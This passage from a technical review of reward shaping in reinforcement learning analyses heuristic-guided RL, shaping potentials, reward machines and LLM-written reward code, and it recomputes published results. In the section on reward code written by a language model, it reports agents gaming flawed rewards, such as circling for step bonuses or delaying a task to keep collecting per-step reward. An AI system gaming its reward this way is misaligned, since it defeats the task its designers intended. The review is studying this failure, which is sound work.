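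A single reward of 0.1 would not outweigh the penalty, so the agent has to give enough weight to later rewards. Suppose, generously, that it earned 0.1 on every step from state 5 on. With γ = 0.9, these rewards would be worth 0.81 at the start, against 0.18 for the penalty. If λ = 0.5 and the heuristic is zero everywhere, the discount factor falls to 0.45. The same rewards would then be worth 0.04 and the penalty 0.09, so the agent goes left and takes the nearby reward of 0.1.

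The bad heuristic in the example uses the state values of this short-sighted policy, and the good one uses those of an agent that moves at random. From the starting state, the random agent earns even less than the short-sighted one, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as the optimal values. With λ = 0.5, which shortens the horizon from 10 steps to less than 2, HuRL finds the best policy with the good heuristic but not with the bad one. As λ approaches 1, HuRL finds the best policy with the bad heuristic as well.

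A heuristic can therefore be useful even if it comes from a poor policy, as long as it ranks the states in the right order, especially those on the way to the reward.

### Regret and bias

Cheng and colleagues split the loss of a learned policy, compared with the best one, into two parts:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = regret + bias

The regret is the loss from solving the reshaped task imperfectly. The bias is the loss that remains even with a perfect solution if the heuristic has made a different policy look best. A small λ shortens the horizon and makes the regret easier to reduce with a limited number of samples, but it gives more weight to the heuristic's mistakes. With λ = 1 there is no bias, but the agent has to learn over the full horizon.

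Let ε be the heuristic's largest error in any state, after adding whatever constant brings it closest to V*. A constant makes no difference because only comparisons between states affect what the agent does. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias is at most

(1 − λγ)² · ε / (1 − γ)²

The factor in front of ε is the square of the ratio of the original horizon to the shortened one, so cutting the horizon to a tenth can multiply the heuristic's error by 100.

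This bound is much looser than it needs to be. It still equals ε at λ = 1, where the bias is exactly zero. An intermediate line of the proof simplifies to the smaller bound 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ). The table compares the two for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01:

| λ | Horizon in steps | Published bound on the bias | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
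| 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the only reward is a 1 at the goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Setting λ = 0.9 cuts the horizon to about an eleventh of its length, and the smaller bound limits the loss to at most 0.20. If the number of samples needed grows with the square of the horizon, the shorter horizon would reduce that number by a factor of about 119.

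Both bounds assume that the heuristic is equally wrong everywhere in the most harmful direction. In practice, overestimates are the greater danger because they attract the agent to bad states. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if in every state at least one action satisfies

r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s)

where h(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. A dead end that the agent can never leave, with no reward and a heuristic value of 0.5, fails this test because 0.99 × 0.5 is less than 0.5. The true values of any fixed policy pass it, however bad the policy is. With an improvable heuristic, the only remaining source of bias is underestimating the states along the best route. This explains why the short-sighted policy's values failed in the chain: they pass the test but are too low on the way to the better rewards.

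### Experiments with simulated robots

The main experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. In Reacher, the only sparse-reward test, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to within 0.01 of a target. The reward is 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else, so the agent gets no guidance until it reaches the target. The heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. Over 30 random seeds per method, plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping both struggled to learn, while HuRL reached optimal performance much faster.

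Four other robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid, received frequent rewards. For these, Cheng and colleagues collected about 500,000 steps from 50 policies saved during earlier training. As the heuristic, they used a network trained on these steps to predict the return from each state. The agents also started from a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions. HuRL generally learned faster, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and on Swimmer it may have settled on a worse policy.

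Combining a lower discount factor with a heuristic sped up learning, but the comparisons suggest that neither is enough alone. HuRL with a heuristic of zero, which tests the lower discount factor by itself, did no better than SAC with the same imitation start, and its best settings on Hopper and Humanoid kept λ close to 1 throughout. SAC with shaping, which had the heuristic but kept the full discount factor, did worse than SAC with the original reward.

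Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results with shaping. One is that shaping changes the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive. The other is that shaping does not give SAC the information that a shorter horizon would be enough. The comparison did not include SAC with both the shaping reward and the lower discount factor, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

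Scale alone is unlikely to explain the Reacher result, because HuRL learned the task even though it changed the scale of the reward substantially. With λ = 0.5, HuRL's reward at a distance of 0.2 from the target is about −10.5 per step instead of −1. The heuristic at that distance is −21, while the worst possible return in Reacher with γ = 0.9 is −10, so HuRL's guarantee of an unchanged range does not apply.

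The comparison also favoured HuRL. Cheng and colleagues chose SAC's learning rates and discount factor for the original reward, trying 300 random combinations, and then tried another 120 to find HuRL's best schedule for λ. They didn't tune SAC again when they added shaping. Shaping might have done better with its own learning rates or a smaller potential, so the experiment is stronger evidence that shaping can fail in a standard set-up than that it must fail.

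Reacher is also a weak test of the argument about long horizons. Its discount factor of 0.9 gave a horizon of only 10 steps, which HuRL cut to about 2. The chosen schedule kept λ near 0.5 throughout training instead of raising it to 1. HuRL succeeded there because distance to the target is such a good guide that the agent never needed to return to the original task.

Hopper is a better test, since its discount factor of 0.999 gives a horizon of 1,000 steps. HuRL did best there with λ at about 0.95, which cuts the horizon to about 20 steps. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, where the horizon is about 48. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the shorter horizon and the heuristic's guidance together caused the faster learning. But raising λ also gives the heuristic less weight, so this test can't separate their effects.

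Cheng and colleagues also combined HuRL with PPO on 16 video games, using the same settings for every game and 20 runs per game. HuRL improved results on half the games and made little difference on most of the others. They acknowledge that a bad heuristic can slow learning with HuRL too.

### Using guidance to direct exploration

One reply to the objection is that guidance can save samples without changing the horizon if the algorithm uses it to decide where to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans using that model plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's value and a factor β ≥ 1 such that the optimal value never exceeds βṼ(s).

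Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, uses this limit in two ways. It makes the bonus for an action tried N times roughly proportional to βṼ/√N instead of H/√N, where H is the length of an episode. It also caps the estimated value of every state at βṼ(s).

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and βṼ is at most 2. Ignoring constants, an exploration bonus of 100/√N after N tries takes a million tries to fall to 0.1, while a bonus of 2/√N takes 400. The cap can also remove whole regions from the search. In the paper's example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side, and without guidance it has to explore both halves. If βṼ is at most 0.3 throughout the wrong half and the agent can get 0.6 in the other, it doesn't need to keep exploring the wrong half.

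Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's regret (here, the total reward it loses while learning) is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The second is the usual bound for UCBVI, but it counts only the states that the designer's estimate could not rule out. If those states are a small part of the environment, the reduction can be large.

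The theorem shows that value estimates can reduce exploration, but it does not cover an ordinary algorithm with a shaped reward. UCBVI-Shaped uses Ṽ to limit its own optimism rather than adding it to the reward, so Gupta and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, had to change the algorithm to get the benefit. The guarantee also depends on the limit being correct. If βṼ is too low along the best route, the limit can keep the agent from finding that route. Gupta and colleagues therefore include a way to learn a suitable β during training.

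### A different measure of length

The objection also depends on the discount factor being a good measure of how hard a task is. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes another measure, based on a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of the task, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time following it with random actions until the episode ends. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step.

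With A actions and episodes of T steps, GORP needs T² · Aᵏ · m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues rewrite this as T² · Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

Three of their examples show how the effective horizon differs from the ordinary horizon. If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about T. If every right action earns a reward of 1, the effective horizon is close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms. It stays close to 1 even if the agent receives those rewards together at the end of the episode, because random play still gives a higher average return after a good first action than after a bad one. The difficulty therefore comes from rewards that random play almost never reaches, and a long delay before the reward need not make a task hard.

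Laidlaw and colleagues calculated bounds on the effective horizon for 155 deterministic environments, and these predicted the learning times of PPO and DQN better than earlier theoretical bounds did. Their environments include DoorKey without shaping, with one fixed layout per grid size and 100 steps per episode:

| DoorKey grid | Effective horizon (upper bound) | Steps PPO needed | Steps DQN needed |
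|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3.6 | 70,000 | 145,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 5.0 | 722,000 | 285,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 6.6 | 835,000 | 723,000 |
| 16 × 16 | 14.1 | over 5 million | over 5 million |

By this measure, exact potential-based shaping doesn't change the length of a task. GORP compares total returns from the same state. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes all of these returns by the same amount, so GORP makes the same choices with or without it. PPO and DQN can still benefit, because they also learn from estimates made partway through an episode.

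Laidlaw and colleagues tested a slightly different kind of shaping. They made 77 shaped versions of 33 Minigrid tasks by adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, without a discount. The potentials were minus the distance to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once. As they describe the formula, it does not reset the potential at the end of an episode, so an agent that finishes with a door open keeps the credit for opening it. This credit can change the effective horizon.

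The predicted and actual changes in learning time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70). Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the results with these correlations and don't count how often shaping helped.

In their figures, bounds that ignore rewards, and so predict no change from shaping, were off by a median factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. This means that in about half the comparisons, shaping sped up or slowed down PPO's learning by a factor of 1.3 or less. The effective horizon's predictions were off by a median factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, so it was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size.

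These small effects come from a favourable selection of tasks. The comparison includes only those that the algorithm solved within 5 million steps both with and without shaping, so it omits tasks that became solvable only with shaping and tasks that shaping stopped the algorithm from solving. The 16 × 16 DoorKey grid, where an agent has most to gain from guidance, is excluded because neither algorithm solved it without shaping.

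## Where the views part: starting values and the sign of the potential

According to Cheng and colleagues, ordinary algorithms make poor use of a potential equal to V* because they keep the full horizon. Müller and Kudenko describe a different obstacle, which arises even with a small table of Q-values. An agent compares each shaped reward with its initial Q-values. If those values are too high or too low, even a perfect potential may fail to guide the agent within its training budget.

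### The first visit to an action

Suppose every entry in the table starts at Q₀. The first time the agent takes an action, the best value in the next state is usually still Q₀ as well. If R′ is the task's reward plus the shaping reward, the target is R′ + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if this exceeds the old value:

R′ + γQ₀ > Q₀, which means R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

If the condition holds, the action now ranks above the untried ones and an ε-greedy agent repeats it. Otherwise the action drops below them, and the agent tries another action on its next visit. With γ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.05 for a table that starts at 1 and −0.05 for one that starts at −1.

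For a potential to guide exploration well, steps to a higher potential should therefore earn more than the threshold, steps to a lower potential should earn less, and staying in place should earn no more than the threshold. Whether a potential meets these requirements depends on the potential itself, Q₀, and the task's reward for an ordinary step.

### A perfect potential that fails

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward only on entering the bottom right corner, 48 steps away. The potential was exactly V*, so optimal moves had a shaped reward of 0. With starting values of 1 or −1, Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle because untried actions had the same value as the optimal ones.

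The best starting value was slightly pessimistic, just below the value of the right actions. Müller and Kudenko give it as 0.01, but the right actions have a value of 0, so their description fits −0.01 better.

The two failures have different causes. The numbers below assume γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the paper's other grid tests. If all the values in the table start at 1, trying an action lowers its value. In the starting corner, a right move lowers its own value from 1 to 0.995, and bumping into a wall lowers that action's value to 0.9945. The agent can hardly tell the two actions apart until the values across the whole table have fallen towards 0. The grid has 624 cells besides the goal, with four actions each, so 100,000 steps allow about 40 visits per action. Each visit lowers the value by about half a per cent, so 40 visits bring it down only to about 0.82.

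If the table starts at −1, almost anything the agent tries looks like an improvement. Bumping into the wall in the starting corner has a shaped reward of −0.0045, well above the threshold of −0.05, so the agent does it again. After 20 bumps, the action's value has risen to about −0.91. If a random move then takes the agent in the right direction, the value of that move rises only to −0.995, so when the agent returns to the corner, it bumps into the wall again. When the agent is more than 14 steps from the goal, even moving away from the goal has a shaped reward above the threshold.

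Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values gives a shorter description of both failures. An agent whose table starts at 1 and who receives shaping from V* learns exactly like an unshaped agent whose table starts at V* + 1. The latter table ranks the states perfectly but overestimates every value by 1. All these runs used the same discount factor, so the long horizon cannot explain why some failed and others succeeded.

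### Shifting the potential

Since a neural network's starting values are hard to set, Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead, by adding a constant in every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

Between two non-terminal states, the constant adds γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b to the shaping reward. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, choosing

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

removes both Q₀ and r from the requirements. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, the designer should choose b = 0.05, which lowers every potential by 1 and so cancels the starting value.

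One experiment used three starting values (−1, 0 and 1) on a grid with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When the goal was the sole source of reward, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting value. A mismatch of 0.05 per step was enough to prevent any improvement.

Scaling up the potential cannot replace shifting it by a constant. The agent loses its whole potential on the step into the goal, so if the goal reward is 1 and the value estimates start at 0, a potential above 1 makes that step look bad. A potential below 0 makes ending the episode attractive anywhere.

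The shift has a similar drawback. A terminal state must keep a potential of 0, so the constant does not cancel on the last step. This matters most when every step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers all other potentials by 20. Any step that ends the episode, including a time-out, then receives an extra 20 points. Müller and Kudenko ended episodes after 250 steps and treated these time-outs as terminal. In some of their five runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned the task. The extra points cancel over the whole episode, as the theory requires, but an agent that has never found the goal cannot learn that reaching it is better than timing out.

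### When small improvements look like losses

Even with the right shift, a potential that rises in small steps can give the wrong signal. If the potential is positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward whenever

δ < Φ(s) · (1 − γ)/γ

Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps of the grid, with γ = 0.95. The first step towards the goal earns 0.020, the twentieth earns nothing, and the forty-seventh loses 0.028. The problem therefore gets worse as the agent approaches the goal. With a negative potential, small steps in the wrong direction can earn a positive reward, mostly far from the goal. (Müller and Kudenko's text has both locations the other way round, but the algebra gives this result.)

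Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially. They replace Φ with 32 to the power of Φ, which makes the shaping reward

32^Φ(s) · (γ · 32^δ − 1)

The sign now depends only on δ. With γ = 0.95, any improvement above 0.015 earns a positive reward, and one step on the grid is an improvement of 0.021. A potential that varies continuously can still change by less than any such threshold, so no choice of base removes the problem completely.

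### The shift in deep learning

Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift with DQN on two standard control problems, with γ = 0.99 and ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point every step until the car reaches the top of the hill, and the potential was the car's speed.

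The theory recommends a b of about −1 for Cart Pole and 1 for Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, agents with b at or below 0 learned faster and ended with better policies than agents without shaping, while agents with positive b almost always failed. Apart from its sign, the exact value of b made little difference. In Mountain Car, only b = 0 and b = 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task, and b = 1 produced the best ones.

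The results fit the theory, but the change to the last step may explain them just as well. In Cart Pole, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so an agent gains about 100 points as soon as it drops the pole. In Mountain Car, the same shift cancels the penalty for ordinary steps and gives about 99 points at the top. The shift therefore rewards failure in Cart Pole and success in Mountain Car, whatever values the network starts with. Müller and Kudenko did not try to match b to the networks' starting values, which were mostly between −1 and 1, because training on some states changes the network's estimates for unvisited states.

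Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also treat the level of the potential as a design choice in *SLOPE*. Their agent uses its own learned Q-values as the potential, but successes are so rare in sparse-reward tasks that ordinary estimates stay low and nearly flat. SLOPE therefore estimates the upper part of the range of possible returns instead of the average. It outperformed other model-based methods on more than 30 tasks, but it also changed how the agent plans and uses demonstrations, so the optimistic estimates may account for only part of the gain.

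### Potentials from a reward machine

A reward machine can supply a potential automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small task in which the agent can trigger any transition with a single action. Value iteration then gives each machine state a value, v*. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v* is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 once it does, because delivery is then one transition away. Terminal states have a value of 0. The method works only for simple reward machines, since it doesn't use the grid or the distances on it.

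Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negative of v* as the potential. Their potentials are −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 once it does, and 0 at the end. The table shows the resulting shaping rewards next to those for the positive sign. "Waiting" covers every step that triggers no event, including ordinary walking.

| Step | Φ = −v* (as published) | Φ = v* |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
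| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration before coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Waiting with coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | −1 |

Delivery also earns the task's own reward of 1, so its total is 2 with the negated potential and 0 with the positive one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the negated potential encourages progress, because waiting earns 0.1 per step with coffee but only 0.09 without it. But the step that fetches the coffee earns 0 instead of 0.09, and after discounting, this loss exactly cancels the later gain. Waiting for ever without coffee is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and fetching coffee at once and then waiting for ever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Breaking a decoration on the first step is also worth 0.9. Only delivering the coffee is worth more, because it also earns the task's own reward.

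The method dates from 2019, when Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues described it in *LTL and Beyond* with the same negation and numbers. They noted that stepping on a decoration earns a positive reward, but argued that an agent can accumulate more reward by avoiding decorations. This is true without discounting, but with γ = 0.9 an agent that never delivers the coffee gains nothing by avoiding them. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also raises the concern that this kind of shaping can reward moves into states where the agent has violated the task's rules. In its experiments, adding partial rewards for progress to shaped reward machines did not consistently help and sometimes made performance worse.

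### What the sign does to the starting values

In their tabular experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to these values. The same holds for CRM, whose extra updates are ordinary Q-learning updates. The next table gives the equivalent starting values for the coffee task:

| Actual start | Shaping | Equivalent start before coffee | Equivalent start with coffee |
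|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Φ = −v* | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Φ = v* | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Φ = −v* | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 0 | Φ = v* | 0.9 | 1.0 |

No true Q-value in this task can exceed 0.9 before the agent has the coffee, or 1 once it does. A starting value of 2 is therefore far too high, and the negated potential removes most of the excess. The potential does not steer the agent towards the coffee, because the equivalent starting values are slightly lower with coffee than without. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the step that fetches the coffee falls from 2 to 1.9 on its first update, while the estimate for an ordinary step falls only to 1.945.

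Lower optimism can still save a lot of time. Each visit without a reward reduces an unshaped estimate by about 5 per cent, so getting from 2 down to 1.1 takes about 12 visits to every action. Without shaping, the first delivery also has a target of 1, so the estimate drops from 2 to 1.5 and the successful action ranks below untried ones. With the negated potential, the target is 2 and the estimate doesn't change.

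The effect reverses for an agent that starts at 0. The negated potential then makes the agent pessimistic, and the reward for breaking decorations becomes a real danger. After one try of each, the estimates are 0.45 for breaking a decoration, 0.045 for an ordinary step and 0 for fetching coffee. With the positive potential, they are −0.45, −0.045 and 0, and the equivalent starting values of 0.9 and 1.0 are just high enough to make the agent optimistic.

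This calculation follows from Wiewiora's theorem. It may explain the results of Toro Icarte and colleagues, but they do not offer it as the reason, and it still needs a direct test.

### How the published results fit

Toro Icarte and colleagues found that automated shaping improved Q-learning and CRM in both of their tabular worlds, OfficeWorld and the Minecraft-like maps, as we would expect from lower optimism. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues had also found significant gains in these two worlds when they added shaping to QRM, running each method 30 times. They do not give their starting values, so their gains are weaker evidence for this explanation.

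Shaping made HRM worse in the tabular worlds, and Toro Icarte and colleagues say they are not certain why. One possible reason is that HRM's subtasks break the rule that terminal states must have a potential of 0. HRM's policy for getting coffee learns from the machine's reward plus a bonus of 1, and its subtask ends when the agent gets the coffee. If the machine's reward includes the shaping, the subtask ends in a state with a potential of −1, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel.

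For coffee five steps away, the policy's return without shaping is 0.66 if it goes straight there and 0 if it never gets there. With shaping, the returns are 0.97 and 0.90. Getting coffee is still better, but the advantage is only a tenth of what it was, and with a bonus below 0.9, waiting forever would give the higher return. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping slightly helped HRM with certain combinations of bonus and starting values, which fits this account.

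The water world, with its moving coloured balls, is the only one of these tests that used neural networks. In 2019, shaping did not help there, which Camacho and colleagues called counter-intuitive. In the later experiments, shaping made every method worse when one network had to learn all ten tasks.

If those networks initially output values near 0, as untrained networks usually do, the negated potential would have made them pessimistic. In two of the tasks, touching a ball of the wrong colour ends the episode. At the start of the three-ball version, this mistake gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.81, while touching the right ball gives 0. Another possible cause is the scale of the rewards. Shaping raises the highest reward from 1 to 2, and networks can be sensitive to this scale, as SAC was in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues.

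### Centring Q-values on zero

Other researchers use the positive sign. In 2020, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place blocks, using camera images as input. They built the machine from demonstrations and gave each of its states the potential

Φ(u) = γ^dist(u)

where dist(u) is the smallest number of transitions to the goal. They adjusted the goal's potential so that the last step follows the same pattern as the others.

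With γ = 0.9, a state two transitions from the goal has a potential of 0.81 and the next one has 0.9. Moving to the next state earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a move that makes no progress earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. Every optimal action then has a Q-value of 0. The robotics team chose this property because large networks train more stably when their targets are near zero. It also comes close to Müller and Kudenko's best case, since a new network's estimates start near the right values and mistakes lower them.

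The guarantee requires that a single action can reliably cause each transition in the reward machine. This holds for the robot, which completes a whole pick or place in one action. It does not hold in OfficeWorld, where fetching coffee may take ten steps and the agent would lose 0.081 on each of the first nine.

The robot had two tasks: stacking two blocks, and putting three coloured blocks on their own plates, which takes six actions. Averaged over ten experiments, DQN with shaping did much better than plain DQN. It reached an acceptable success rate after about 1,500 training updates, compared with 200 for an agent that also received the machine's state as an input. However, half of each training batch came from demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the best agent on the stacking task received the machine's state but no shaping. The potential may therefore have helped mainly by passing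 back value from the successes in the demonstrations.

The robotics paper states that *LTL and Beyond* used the same potential, but the potential given in *LTL and Beyond* has the opposite sign. It is therefore unclear which sign the 2019 experiments used. If it was positive, pessimism cannot explain why shaping failed to help in the water world in 2019.

More recent work on reward machines with unreliable event detectors also gives higher potentials to states nearer the goal. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and Parac and colleagues both do this for the coffee task. Because the agent cannot be sure which machine state it is in, both average the potentials, weighted by how likely each state is. With potentials of 0.9 before coffee and 1 with it, an agent that is 70 per cent sure it has coffee would have a potential of 0.97.

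### Shaping a cost instead of a reward

The choice of potential also made a large difference in an experiment in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). The agent learns a task while a backup policy takes over whenever an action looks too risky. A finite-state machine tracks whether the agent is about to break a safety rule, and the backup policy learns to minimise a cost of 1 for breaking it.

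Goodall and Belardinelli computed the machine's values with the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, but added the shaping to the cost without negating those values. States closer to a violation have higher values, so moving towards a violation increases the cost. In terms of reward, this is a negated potential, which makes sense here because the machine's end state is the one to avoid. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which sign suits the coffee task.

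They also tried a second potential, based on how many transitions separate each state from the machine's initial state. It rewards the agent for returning to that state quickly. The test used a 15 × 15 grid world and a safety rule whose machine has 22 states. Two learning methods responded as follows:

| Method | Automated shaping | Shaping based on distance to the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG without a model of the environment | Slightly unstable, with a suboptimal final policy | More stable, with an optimal final policy |
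| QL-λ, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward | Collapsed to the safest policy, which earned no reward | Better safety and better task performance |

Both methods learned slowly without counterfactual experience. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse of QL-λ to its delicate balance between reward and penalty. They weighted costs by 10 in this type of grid, so a shaping cost of 0.1 would cancel a goal reward of 1. The same machine and shaping formula thus helped or harmed both methods depending on the values assigned to the machine's states. These results come from a single environment, and Goodall and Belardinelli did not vary the starting values.

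### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test directly whether the level of optimism explains the published gains, researchers could train Q-learning and CRM agents on the OfficeWorld coffee task with each combination of potential (negated, positive or none) and starting Q-table value (0, 1 or 2). If it does, the negated potential should help when the tables start at 2 and hurt when they start at 0, and the positive potential should do the opposite.

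The most informative comparison is between the published set-up and unshaped agents whose starting values are all 1.05. These agents have almost the same optimism as the shaped ones, but no information about the stages of the task. If they learn equally fast, the reward machine's values helped only by providing a better starting level. At the running times that Toro Icarte and colleagues report for a single OfficeWorld task, 60 runs of each of the nine combinations would take about 20 minutes for Q-learning and two hours for CRM.

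In the water world, researchers could reverse the sign of the potential and, separately, add a constant of 1 to the network's output to make its starting values optimistic. If pessimism caused the harm, either change should remove most of it. If the positive sign does just as badly with starting values near 0, the cause is more likely to be the scale of the rewards or the way a network spreads its errors between states.

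## Where the views part: mistaken or badly built rewards

A potential with the wrong sign can slow an agent's learning considerably, but the agent is still learning the right task. Other mistakes in an added reward change the task or hide part of it from the agent, in which case more training may not help.

### Errors that fade and errors that stay

If a Q-learning agent's potential is 0.3 too high in one state, the effect is the same, by Wiewiora's equivalence, as starting that state's Q-values 0.3 too high. With a learning rate of 0.5 and correct estimates for the next states, each visit halves the error, so it is below 0.001 after ten visits.

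Suppose instead that the reward function gives 0.3 for a useless action. The agent gets this reward every time it takes the action, so its estimate of the action's value settles at least 0.3 too high, and repeating the action doesn't correct the error. If the agent can repeat the action on every step, the error grows to 0.3/(1 − γ), which is 30 when γ = 0.99.

False labels cause a different problem. Suppose a detector reports that the agent has picked up coffee, and 65 per cent of its reports are true. After such a report, the Q-value of stepping into the office settles at 0.65. That is the right average, but the true value is 1 if the agent has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. More trips make the average more precise, but the agent still can't tell whether it has the coffee on a given trip.

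An error in the potential fades only where the agent keeps collecting data. If the potential steers the agent away from the right route, the agent may not correct the error before training ends. In HuRL, the bias from a poor heuristic similarly disappears once λ reaches 1, but the agent also needs enough training after that point.

### Reward code written by a language model

Wang and colleagues obtained a wide range of faulty rewards by having a language model write them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read a description of each task and wrote a Python function that computed the reward at every step. The researchers then trained PPO agents with these functions on nine Minigrid tasks and four simulated-robot tasks. Most conditions had ten random seeds, and training on the grid tasks lasted 3,000 episodes.

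In a second condition, the model could revise its first draft up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained for 500 episodes, and a program checked the results for warning signs, such as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent. The model then used its old code, the results and any warnings to write a new version. A fresh agent trained with the final version for the full 3,000 episodes.

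Two faults were common in the first drafts. Wang and colleagues call one of them reward flooding, where small rewards on many steps outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One reward function for the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

If every second action is a step forward, circling until the usual limit of 640 steps earns 6.4 points, while solving the task in 20 steps earns about 1.2. Discounted at γ = 0.99, the two returns are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.99. But the agent is rewarded for walking almost at once and may never find the goal.

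The other common fault was misreading the interface. Some functions used the wrong numbers for Minigrid's actions, where 0 turns the agent left and 2 moves it forward. Others looked up information that the environment does not provide. When the prompt listed every action and available field, all the accepted functions passed an automatic check for such errors.

A flooded reward for the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid improved over three revisions. The first version gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door, so the agent gained more reward by delaying. In the trial run, 29 per cent of episodes succeeded. The next version replaced the reward for holding the key with one for getting farther to the right than before, which raised success to 67 per cent. After two more revisions, the function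 had only one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still too long, and the agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes after full training.

### Where the code helped and where it hurt

The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes for six of the grid tasks, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Task | No added reward | First draft | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
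| DoorKey 5 × 5 | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 85.3 ± 31.4% | 99.7 ± 0.5% | 99.9 ± 0.3% |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3 ± 1.1% | 58.3 ± 47.3% | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3% | 31.2 ± 37.1% | 86.7 ± 28.5% | 29.2 ± 17.8% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3% | 15.8 ± 7.8% | 24.3 ± 10.3% | 18.9 ± 5.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7% | 38.2 ± 19.3% | 54.4 ± 13.7% | 63.1 ± 15.6% |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2% | 19.9 ± 6.5% | 23.3 ± 7.2% | 17.7 ± 2.9% |

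The gains came on tasks with keys and doors, where the steps to reward are obvious. In LavaGap, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, none of the added rewards beat the task's own reward. Results varied widely between seeds, though. The revised code scored 10 points lower than the task's reward alone, but that difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could be chance. The first drafts' 26-point deficit, at 2.7 standard errors, is less likely to be chance.

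FourRooms gives the clearest case of harm. The agent only has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, so there is no key or door to reward. Rewards written by people lowered success by 9.5 points, almost six standard errors, so human designers, too, can make a task harder by adding rewards.

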